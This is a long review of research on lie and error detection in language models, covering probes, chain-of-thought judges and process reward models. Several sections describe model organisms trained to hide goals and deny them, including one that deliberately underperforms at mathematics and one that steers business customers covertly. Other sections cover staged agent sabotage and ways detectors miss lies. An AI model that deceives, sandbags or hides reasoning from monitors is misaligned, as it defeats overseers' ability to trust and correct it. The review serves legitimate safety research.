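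A separate experiment did test error detection, using probes that read the first 128 tokens (pieces of words) of a mathematics solution and predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Among four models, probes trained on one model and moved to another scored 0.78, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the target model. Probes moved to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.52, barely above chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.79, so the model's activations did contain signs of its errors, but the moved probes failed to detect them.

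### Descendants of the same model

Many new models are made by training an existing one further, which may change its coordinates so little that a probe needs no map. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a *distilled* model, trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

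The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is partly because a probe responds only to the part of an activation that lies along its own direction, so after a rotation of 35° it should keep $\cos 35°$, or 82%, of the separation between the two groups. With the normal curves used earlier, reducing a separation of 2.5 standard deviations to 82% of its size lowers AUROC only from 0.96 to 0.93. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% calculated for a 35° rotation.

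Duan, by contrast, found large losses after further training, but they depended heavily on what the probe was trained to detect. Across all of Duan's updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal data, but in only 8% of cases for probes trained on XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that use similar words, such as killing a person and killing a computer process. Tsatsos also trained his probes on XSTest prompts, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

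AUROC again understated some of the losses. For Duan's probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median fall was 0.014 in AUROC but 12 percentage points in sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate. Duan repaired the outdated probes without new labels by realigning the updated model's activations with the old model's. In a targeted test, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

A probe that still works after a model update may be detecting superficial cues. Tsatsos's probes also flagged 29% to 42% of a second set of prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. If a probe partly detects alarming language, it may transfer well because every model represents such language in a similar way.

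### Does the label depend on the model?

Tsatsos, like Duan, gave the old and new models identical prompts, and whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on which model receives it. The cases therefore could not become subtler as the models improved. Such a test measures whether two models represent the same distinction in compatible ways. Model errors differ from harmful requests because a new model makes its own errors, which may be harder to detect.

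The table shows results for both kinds of test, from Alpman and Altun and from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*.

| What the probe predicts | Depends on the model's behaviour? | Moved probe | Probe trained on the target | Above-chance performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is harmful | No | 0.97 | 0.98 | 99% |
| Whether a given answer is true | No | 0.82 | 0.87 | 86% |
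| Which option is correct (1B to 70B Llama) | No | 0.95 | 0.96 | 97% |
| Whether the model's solution will be correct (four models) | Yes | 0.78 | 0.82 | 88% |
| Whether the model's solution will be correct (GPT-OSS-20B) | Yes | 0.52 | 0.79 | 8% |
| Whether the model will give in to a user's opinion | Yes | 0.71 | 0.78 | 75% |

Probes transfer worst on tests that depend on the model's behaviour, although the four-model result shows that such probes can transfer well. The last row shows one reason for failure. Alpman and Altun tested whether a model would change its answer to match a user's stated bias, and the models often did so on different prompts. Where the bias opposed the model's original answer, this difference between models accounted for 98% of the loss. A better map would barely have helped, because the probe had learned which prompts change the old model's answer. The test covered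 only 32 claims, so the exact share is uncertain.

Training a fresh probe on the new model helps to separate incompatible activations from subtler errors. On GPT-OSS-20B the fresh probe worked, so the moved probe's failure says little about whether the errors were subtle. If fresh probes also did worse on stronger models, incompatibility could not be the reason. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a fresh linear probe on each of their three Qwen3 models:

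| AUROC of a fresh linear probe | 0.6B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The larger models' errors were harder to detect in mathematics, easier in medicine and about the same in trivia. Subtler errors could explain the mathematics result, but wrong answer keys in GSM8K may also have contributed. The improvement in medicine is partly because the smallest model's probe did barely better than chance. Transferring probes between models saves little labelling. Alpman and Altun found that a probe trained from scratch on the new model could match a transferred one with about 4 labelled examples for harmful requests, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for the difficulty of mathematics problems.

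## Do lie detectors tested on staged lies catch trained ones?

Training a fresh probe on each new model takes labelled examples, and lies are especially hard to collect because models seldom lie in ways that researchers can confirm. Most studies therefore stage the lies by telling a model to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the user asks whether a statement is true and the *system prompt* (instructions given before the user's message) tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. An answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudges a statement that it otherwise judges correctly.

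Staged lies and the honest answers they are compared with are much like the clear-cut cases in a medical case-control study, with little in between. The lies come with explicit orders to lie, and the honest answers often come with explicit orders to be honest, so a detector can score well just by recognising the orders. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography, and it perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, though with only 12 facts per subject. Every lie followed the same role-play prompt and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so, as Nyoma acknowledges, the probe may have detected the prompt rather than the lie.

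Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested what happens without that clue. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first version, all the false answers came from the characters, so the system prompt revealed which answers were false. In the second, they placed both true and false answers after the same character's prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly in the second version.

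All eight also failed at least one of three tests that separated truth from something that normally accompanies it. In one, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience instead of falsehood would flag the correct answer. A simple linear probe that the researchers trained on more varied data passed all three, so the earlier probes' training data was probably a bigger problem than their design.

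### When is a false statement a lie?

Most of this research counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. For staged lies about trivia, there is reasonable evidence that the model believes this, because it gives the right answer when it isn't told to lie.

It is much harder to establish what a model believes when the lie comes from training. Researchers test detectors on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to show a known fault. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. The training may instead have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the words by reflex. In either case the model isn't lying, so a lie detector that finds nothing is correct.

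Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Several creators had checked only that the behaviour appeared. Many of the organisms were also versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Even before being trained as a model organism, it falsely confessed on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions, for example by saying it had a hidden objective.

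Role-play makes it even harder to determine what a model believes, because a model playing a flat-earther might temporarily adopt the character's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues count its answers as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant and expose users to the same falsehoods. Cooney and colleagues treat such cases as possible labelling mistakes. A probe that classified these answers as honest because it tracked the character's beliefs would be wrong by the first standard but might be right by the second.

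Testing lie detectors is also circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can already expose. This could make a lie detector look better, much as the smear test looked better among women whose earlier smears had been abnormal. The subtlest lies, in which the model's belief never shows, can't be included. Smith and Chughtai (2025) note the common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely difficult to tell from an honest model by its behaviour. They add that many of the problems they discuss affect detectors that question a model as well as those that read its internals.

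### Staged lies by 31 models

For their staged lies, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question twice, once with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once with one that led the model to lie. The 64 lying prompts covered a range of motives, including pressure, role-play and direct orders. The test set had about 5,000 answers, and the researchers ran four detectors on it:

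| Detector | Evidence it uses |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's reasoning and answer, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer; trained on factual statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when someone asks afterwards whether it lied |
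| Unrelated-questions classifier | How strongly the model leans towards "yes" or "no" on 50 follow-up questions that have nothing to do with the lie |

The detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and the model's score on a general index of ability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy rose from 64% on Qwen3-4B to 91% on GLM-5.1. But the trend was loose. The probe scored 84% on both Kimi K2.6, the most capable of the 31 models, and Llama-3.3-70B, one of the least capable.

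This fits the idea that stronger models represent truth more clearly. But it provides little evidence about whether newer models' lies are subtler, because the researchers chose how to make the models lie and used the same kinds of prompt for all of them.

### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues then built 13 model organisms of seven types from two similar models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type always assumed that the user was a woman, another that the user was a man, and a third deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. The other four had habits such as inventing citations on AI safety or promoting themselves over rival models. All 13 described their hidden behaviour in their reasoning but denied it when asked.

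To make an organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, mixed with ordinary trivia. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the responses to make them more consistent. The researchers then removed the system prompt and trained the model on the questions and edited responses, so that it would behave this way without instructions.

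They also checked whether the organisms acted on their supposed beliefs in new situations. In one test, the user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. An organism trained to believe the user was a woman chose the feminine form, *je suis allée*, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The gender organisms built on Qwen 3.6 assumed the trained gender in 78% of such tests, and those built on Qwen 3.5 did so in 60%. An organism from an earlier benchmark, trained with the same secret, did so in 49%.

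Three of the four detectors did much worse on these trained lies. The table gives the median for each:

| | AUROC, staged lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, staged lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.93 | 0.62 | 85% | 50% |

The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 82% on the trained lies.

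### How much of the drop is due to training?

AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy, which suggests that misplaced thresholds caused part of the drop. The researchers set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes were equally good at ranking trained lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, yet their balanced accuracies were 52% and 65%. With the normal curves used earlier, the best possible balanced accuracy for a given AUROC is

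$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

which is 68% for an AUROC of 0.75. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to that. For the Apollo probe, worse ranking would account for about half of the 33-point drop and a badly placed threshold for the rest. For the unrelated-questions classifier, even the best threshold would give only about 59%.

The Apollo probe's sensitivity fell from 96% to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold. The original code was meant to set the threshold at the score that only 1% of honest responses exceed. Instead, it pooled the token scores from all the responses and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. Since sensitivity fell after the correction, the original threshold must have been too low, and the probe would have flagged more than 1% of honest responses.

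The type of lie also changed between the two tests. The staged lies were wrong answers to trivia questions, while the trained lies were the model's denials about itself. To separate this change from the effect of training, the researchers gave the ordinary Qwen 3.5 model the system prompts behind the gender organisms, so that it told the same lies because it was instructed to.

| Staged version of the gender secret | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
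|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.68 | 50% |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.65–0.70 | 51% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.90–0.93 | 85% |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.96 | 86–90% |

The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier also failed on the staged version, so the organisms' training can't be the main reason they failed on the gender organisms. Both detectors had learned to detect false statements about the world and did poorly on a different kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the staged version, so its drop on the trained organisms probably comes from their training. The researchers ran this comparison for only one of the hidden behaviours, and the others may differ.

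The judge's 82% is partly due to how the researchers chose the lies. They kept only those in which the organism's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which favours a detector that reads the reasoning. Even with this advantage, the judge did worse than it had on staged lies by the two ordinary Qwen models, where its balanced accuracies were 95% and 97%.

The researchers retrained the two probes and the classifier for every model, including each organism, so these results test whether the detectors work on a new kind of lie rather than whether a detector trained on one model works on another. The organisms may be easier to catch than models that learned to lie in some other way, because they learned from text a model wrote under instructions. Cooney and colleagues note that real lying could emerge at any stage of training and might look quite different inside the model.

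### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) had already found detectors unreliable across different kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets. Two datasets come from model organisms, and the rest use instructions, games or pressure to make ordinary models lie. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions were near chance on most datasets. A language-model judge did best overall.

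But the judge could not detect one kind of lie, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although other tests show that it does. Llama-3.3-70B gave the same reply, "I do not know the answer", in 78 cases where it was lying and in 112 where it was not. A judge that reads only the text cannot tell these replies apart unless it knows what Llama knows.

Probes could in principle detect the difference, but the benchmark's main probe rated most of the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies, with an AUROC of 0.12. When Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a deeper layer of the model, it generally rated the lies as more deceptive, but it still caught none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

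A high score on this dataset can also be misleading. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every denial, true or false, has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. To rule out this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues compared only identically worded answers. They also built a detector for knowledge instead of deception. They wrote the same denial into the model's reply after 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. They then used the average difference in activations between the two sets as a direction. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth.

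When the researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. In a related dataset, a model counts as lying if it answers a hazardous multiple-choice question correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly in a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key for Llama's responses. Its answers differed from the key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest, so some of the apparent lies may be correct answers.

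### Learning one kind of lie

Later studies suggest that detectors often learn the features of one type of lie rather than lying in general. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play lies by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on three other kinds of deception:

| AUROC | Probe trained on role-play lies | Probe trained on the same kind of deception |
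|---|---|---|
| Denying insider trading when questioned | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Concealing insider trading in a report | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The model was the same throughout, and the last column shows that its activations contained strong signs of every kind of deception. The probe trained on role-play lies had mostly learned features that did not generalize to the other kinds.

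Training whole models as detectors has the same weakness. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a 2026 paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families and trained Gemma 3 models to detect whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than the same models before training. Training on more kinds of lie did not help.

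A larger model could do much better without any training. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about its own lies, while the smallest models scored near chance. Every model did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked whether "you" had.

However, Hopkins and colleagues doubt their own labels, about a quarter of which changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. Some of the supposed lies may have been random changes of answer, and others may have been reasons the model made up because it had no access to the real cause of its choice. A detector trained on such labels would learn to spot confusion as well as lies.

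Anthropic's earlier tests, from November 2025, also favoured simple questioning. Anthropic describes the subjects as a diverse set of dishonest model organisms. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy website, the tests used five settings, and models asked separately to classify their own statements detected their lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. General honesty training raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. The summary suggests that coherent, strategic deception does not arise easily, since models trained to lie could still identify their lies. The result could equally mean that these organisms were easy cases. Cooney and colleagues add that probes like Apollo's did poorly on one of the models in these tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

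Results were similarly uneven in a public competition in July 2026, where teams had to detect lies told by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, using a judge with 9 billion. EleutherAI, a research group that competed, reports that the organisers' basic judge had an average AUROC of 0.96 on one dataset but 0.53 to 0.61 on the other. One of the organisers' probes was tested on two models on the same dataset and scored 0.99 on a Qwen model and 0.48 on a Nemotron model.

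EleutherAI raised the same small judge's scores on the harder dataset to between 0.86 and 0.92 by having it answer the question itself and list the claims in the suspect's reply before deciding whether the reply is deceptive. This turns much of lie detection into fact-checking, which works when the lie is about something the judge knows. EleutherAI says it is unclear how a judge weaker than its suspect could detect, for instance, lies about how to weigh evidence or reports that mislead by leaving things out.

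### A more favourable result

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on Cooney and colleagues' organisms by training on far more varied data. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation. In many of the transcripts, a model has given a true or false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the model replies "Yes" or "No". The labels don't depend on which model is speaking, so the same transcripts can train a probe for any model. The main probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers, rather than just one, over the last exchange.

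The table compares it with the Did-You-Lie probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues read most of the older probe's scores from a chart, so those are approximate.

| AUROC on trained lies | Did-You-Lie probe | *Telling FIBS* probe |
|---|---|---|
| Four organisms with hidden habits | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Two gender organisms | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics organism | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Roughly half of the gain seems to come from the probe's design, because single-layer linear probes trained on the same transcripts reached a median of 0.86 at the best layer. The rest could come from the training data or other differences, including the honest answers used for comparison.

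In this comparison, the probe processed each denial together with the organism's preceding reasoning, which stated the hidden goal. A harder test removed the reasoning and asked the organism whether it had responded truthfully. On that test, the median AUROC was 0.91 across the seven organisms and an eighth that the researchers had trained. At a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest answers, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, which is about what the normal curves predict for an AUROC of 0.91.

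Asking the organism whether it had been truthful worked almost as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how strongly it favoured "No" over "Yes" as the answer. This had a median AUROC of 0.91 and caught 39% of the lies at the same threshold. The large training set and complex probe therefore added little beyond this simple question on these organisms.

Both methods did worst on the organism that deliberately underperforms in mathematics, and the probe caught only 5% of its lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about it out of context. When the conversation included an example of the organism answering a mathematics question badly, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but the example also puts some evidence of the behaviour into the transcript, which makes the denial more like the falsehoods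 in the training data. To explain a missed lie by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying, researchers need evidence of what the model believed that doesn't come from the detector.

The probe's results on the eighth organism depended heavily on context. This model was trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free customers, whom it was not steering. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would have found no sign of the goal.

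The researchers also tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody had planted for an experiment. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions. On six such models, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest, where they scored 0.61 to 0.80. But the researchers used only answers that a language model had rated above 90 or below 10 on a 0-to-100 scale of deceptiveness, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. Leaving out the less clear-cut answers makes the probes look better than they would be on everything the models write.

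In the last set of tests, AI agents carried out long tasks on simulated computer systems, and some had secret instructions to do something the user had not asked for. The best probes identified the unauthorised steps with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, slightly ahead of the best language-model monitors that saw only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at strict thresholds. On the largest Qwen model, at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a monitor using Kimi K3.

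This sabotage was staged, though, and the probes read activations computed from text that included the secret instructions, which the text monitors never saw. The instructions can't explain the whole result, because the probes also had to tell the unauthorised steps from harmless earlier steps by the same agent. But the tests don't show how well the probes would detect sabotage by an agent without such instructions.

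### Do chains of thought stay readable as models grow?

Cooney and colleagues published the chain-of-thought judge's score for every model, which gives a rough measure of how readable the reasoning is. The table groups the models by the index of ability mentioned above, on which they ranged from 9 to 54:

| Models | Number | Median balanced accuracy of the judge | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate reasoning (Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and 3) | 4 | 56% | 52–60% |
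| Reasoning, index below 20 | 7 | 92% | 85–96% |
| Reasoning, index 20 to 40 | 10 | 96% | 74–98% |
| Reasoning, index above 40 | 11 | 98% | 86–99% |

The judge's accuracy differs most, by far, between models that write out their reasoning and models that don't. The four that don't are also among the weakest, so they account for part of the correlation between the judge's accuracy and model capability. Among the reasoning models, the judge still did somewhat better on the more capable ones. It also did better on larger models within a family. Its balanced accuracy rose from 85% to 92% between the 4- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and from 92% to 98% between the 4- and 122-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5. The lowest scores in the two more capable groups, 74% and 86%, were for two models from MiniMax, so the developer can matter as well as size.

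On this evidence, larger models' reasoning has not become harder to read. But the judge also saw the answers, so its score doesn't measure the reasoning alone. The lies were also staged, and nobody told the models to hide them in their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring may become harder if more capable models gain more control over their written reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues give two more reasons why a model's chain of thought may become less informative. Several developers have accidentally let the content of the reasoning affect a model's rewards during training, which can change what the model writes. Models are also becoming able to do more without writing out their reasoning. If a model can plan a lie that way, its chain of thought may remain readable but contain no trace of the lie.

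## Can a detector trained on easy errors learn to find hard ones?

Researchers can label easy errors quickly, but an expert may take hours to find a hard one, or miss it. It would therefore help if a detector could learn from easy errors what makes an answer wrong and then recognise it in hard ones. This is plausible because language models learn a great deal about facts and mathematics before anyone trains them as detectors. A model may already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and the labelled examples may only need to pick out that distinction from the others it makes.

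Success depends on which signs of error the detector picks up. Take a probe that reads two independent signals, each with a standard deviation of 1. One is a surface sign, such as clumsy wording, which averages 2 points higher in obvious errors than in sound answers but no higher in subtle errors. The other signal reflects the mistake itself and averages 1.5 points higher in both kinds of error. If the probe uses the difference between class averages, it weights each signal by how much that signal rises in the training errors. Where the surface sign rises by $a$ on average in training, the probe separates subtle errors from sound answers by

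$$d = \frac{1.5^2}{\sqrt{a^2 + 1.5^2}}$$

standard deviations. With the normal curves used earlier, this gives:

| Errors in the training set | AUROC, obvious errors | AUROC, subtle errors | Subtle errors caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obvious | 0.96 | 0.74 | 23% |
| Half obvious, half subtle | 0.95 | 0.81 | 35% |
| All subtle | 0.86 | 0.86 | 44% |

The probe trained only on obvious errors learns something about subtle ones, but it puts most of its weight on a signal that doesn't help detect them. Replacing half of the training errors with subtle ones recovers more than half of the lost performance on subtle errors, with almost no decline on obvious ones. A developer who tested only on obvious errors would see no reason to make this change.

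### The early evidence

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned a character called Alice and to make errors when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on only Alice's easy questions. These probes did slightly worse on Alice's hard questions than probes with wider training. They could also recover much of the truth on Bob's hard questions, where the model's answers were unreliable. This is encouraging, but the models had learned to give wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer, and a probe can't recover an answer that the model doesn't know.

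In the same year, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

For example, if these three accuracies were 81%, 60% and 90%, in the order they appear in the formula, the strong model would have recovered 70% of the gap. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. With an extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. GPT-4 recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

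A detector can become more accurate than whoever labelled its training data, but this is harder if the labeller's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, if a weak labeller marks every subtle error as correct, training rewards the detector for doing the same.

In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalisation in mathematics. They trained graders on the easier problems in a competition benchmark, then used the graders to choose between solutions to the harder ones. The graders helped, even though they were trained without any labelled solutions to hard problems.

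In the more recent *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. They argue that the usual datasets make these methods look better than they are, because truth is the most prominent difference between the examples, the training set is balanced, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties and tested a range of standard methods, some trained on easy examples and others without labels. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods recovered only part of the lost performance.

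Ordinary model output can lack all three properties. Its tone or subject may stand out more than its accuracy, errors may be rare, and many statements are only partly right.

### How to grade a single step

Sun and colleagues' graders were process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Some of these models learn from human labels. The best-known collection of such labels, PRM800K, covers more than 800,000 steps from solutions by a version of GPT-4. Human labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels automatically.

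Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, used a common method. A model wrote 15 solutions to each problem. From each step of each solution, the same model then continued to a final answer 16 times, and the researchers counted how many continuations reached the right one. A *soft* label is the share $c$ that did. A *hard* label is 1 if any did and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues proposed a compromise, which for right-or-wrong answers works out as

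$$r = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\eta}\right),$$

where a larger $\eta$ brings the label closer to the hard one. If 4 of the 16 continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. The compromise is 0.48 for $\eta = 2$ and 0.86 for $\eta = 10$, the two values they used in their main experiments.

All of these labels measure whether a particular model can finish the problem from that point, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a weak model succeeds in 1 of 16 attempts from a correct but unusual step, and a strong model succeeds in 12 of 16. The soft label is 0.06 with the weak model and 0.75 with the strong one. A grader trained on the weak model's labels would learn to score the step low, and would wrongly flag it when a stronger model used it. A wrong step can also get a high label if the model corrects the error later.

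### Grading a stronger model's solutions

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a grader works when its training data comes from a weaker model than the one it grades. The grader chose one solution from several candidates, judging each by its lowest-scoring step. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right on 500 competition problems. In the first row, the same model wrote the training data and the candidates, while in the second row a stronger model wrote the candidates.

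| Candidates from | Training data from | One solution, no grader | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | The same model | 29.4% | 35.6% | 38.9% | 41.9% |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.5% | 70.4% |

The grader trained on weaker data still raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but accuracy stopped improving beyond about eight candidates. With soft labels, it fell from 69.3% with 16 candidates to 68.3% with 64, perhaps because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the grader overrates.

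In another test, graders trained on Mistral's solutions chose between solutions by a stronger DeepSeek model. Accuracy again rose more slowly as candidates were added than it had with Mistral's own solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a grader trained on a weak model's data may undervalue steps that only a stronger model can complete. Graders that scored only whole solutions became less accurate as the number of candidates grew, so labelling individual steps may have helped the training transfer to the stronger model.

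The weaker training data can't be the whole explanation, because graders trained on DeepSeek-Math-7B's solutions also gained less from extra candidates when they chose among that model's own solutions. Nobody trained a grader on OpenMath2's solutions for comparison, so we don't know how much the weaker data hurt performance. Like AUROC, choosing the best candidate depends only on how the grader ranks solutions, so it can't show whether the grader's threshold still suits the stronger model.

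### When weaker data seemed to help

In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) improved a grader by adding a weaker model's solutions to its training data. The grader first looks for mathematical errors and inconsistencies in a step, then uses those results to score the step. They trained one version on about 350,000 samples from PRM800K and another on the same data plus about 50,000 solutions by Mistral-7B.

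The extra data raised the grader's score from 65.2 to 69.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a solution. On PRMBench, which includes subtler faults such as circular logic, the score rose from 65.0 to 67.7. Pala and colleagues suggest that the grader learned to recognise common patterns of failure from a weaker model's mistakes. When they used 200,000 Mistral solutions instead of 50,000, both scores fell slightly, to 68.75 and 67.4.

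The researchers did not test their explanation, and others are possible. The extra solutions may have helped simply by adding variety. Their labels may also have been unusually clean, because the researchers kept only steps where a language model's verdict matched the automatic label. Adding 50,000 solutions from a strong model, filtered the same way, would have shown whether the weakness of Mistral's solutions mattered.

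The weaker data also supplemented stronger data rather than replacing it. The next table includes one of Sun and colleagues' graders and a grader trained only on automatically labelled data from Mistral.

| ProcessBench score | Training labels | School problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | Automatic | 50.4 | 13.8 |
| Sun and colleagues' 7B grader | Human | 48.4 | 28.5 |
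| Pala and colleagues, without Mistral data | Mostly human | 74.1 | 58.7 |
| Pala and colleagues, with Mistral data | Mixed | 77.9 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Automatic | 82.4 | 67.5 |

Every grader did worse on the olympiad problems, but the size of the drop varied widely. The best grader in the table learned from about 1.5 million automatically labelled samples, so automatic labels don't necessarily make a grader bad. The graders that started from models already good at mathematics did best. Easy examples may teach a detector more if the model it starts from can already handle the hard problems.

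### Marking errors token by token

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to mark the faulty tokens in a solution without dividing it into steps. All the training solutions were GPT-4o-mini's answers to mathematics problems. Four other models marked the errors, and the researchers combined their labels, weighting the more reliable models more heavily. For the tests, GPT-5 and o3 labelled the mathematics, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the code.

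Harder problems alone did not lower the detector's score much. With GPT-4o-mini as the solver, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 64.6% on flawed solutions to the 500 competition problems, and between 63.6% and 68.9% on three sets of harder ones. Its score fell when the researchers switched the solver to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is better at mathematics, or switched the task to programming. They then retrained it on mathematics and code from both models.

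| F1 on flawed solutions | Trained on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics | Retrained on both models and both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, mathematics | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 49.4% | 73.6% |
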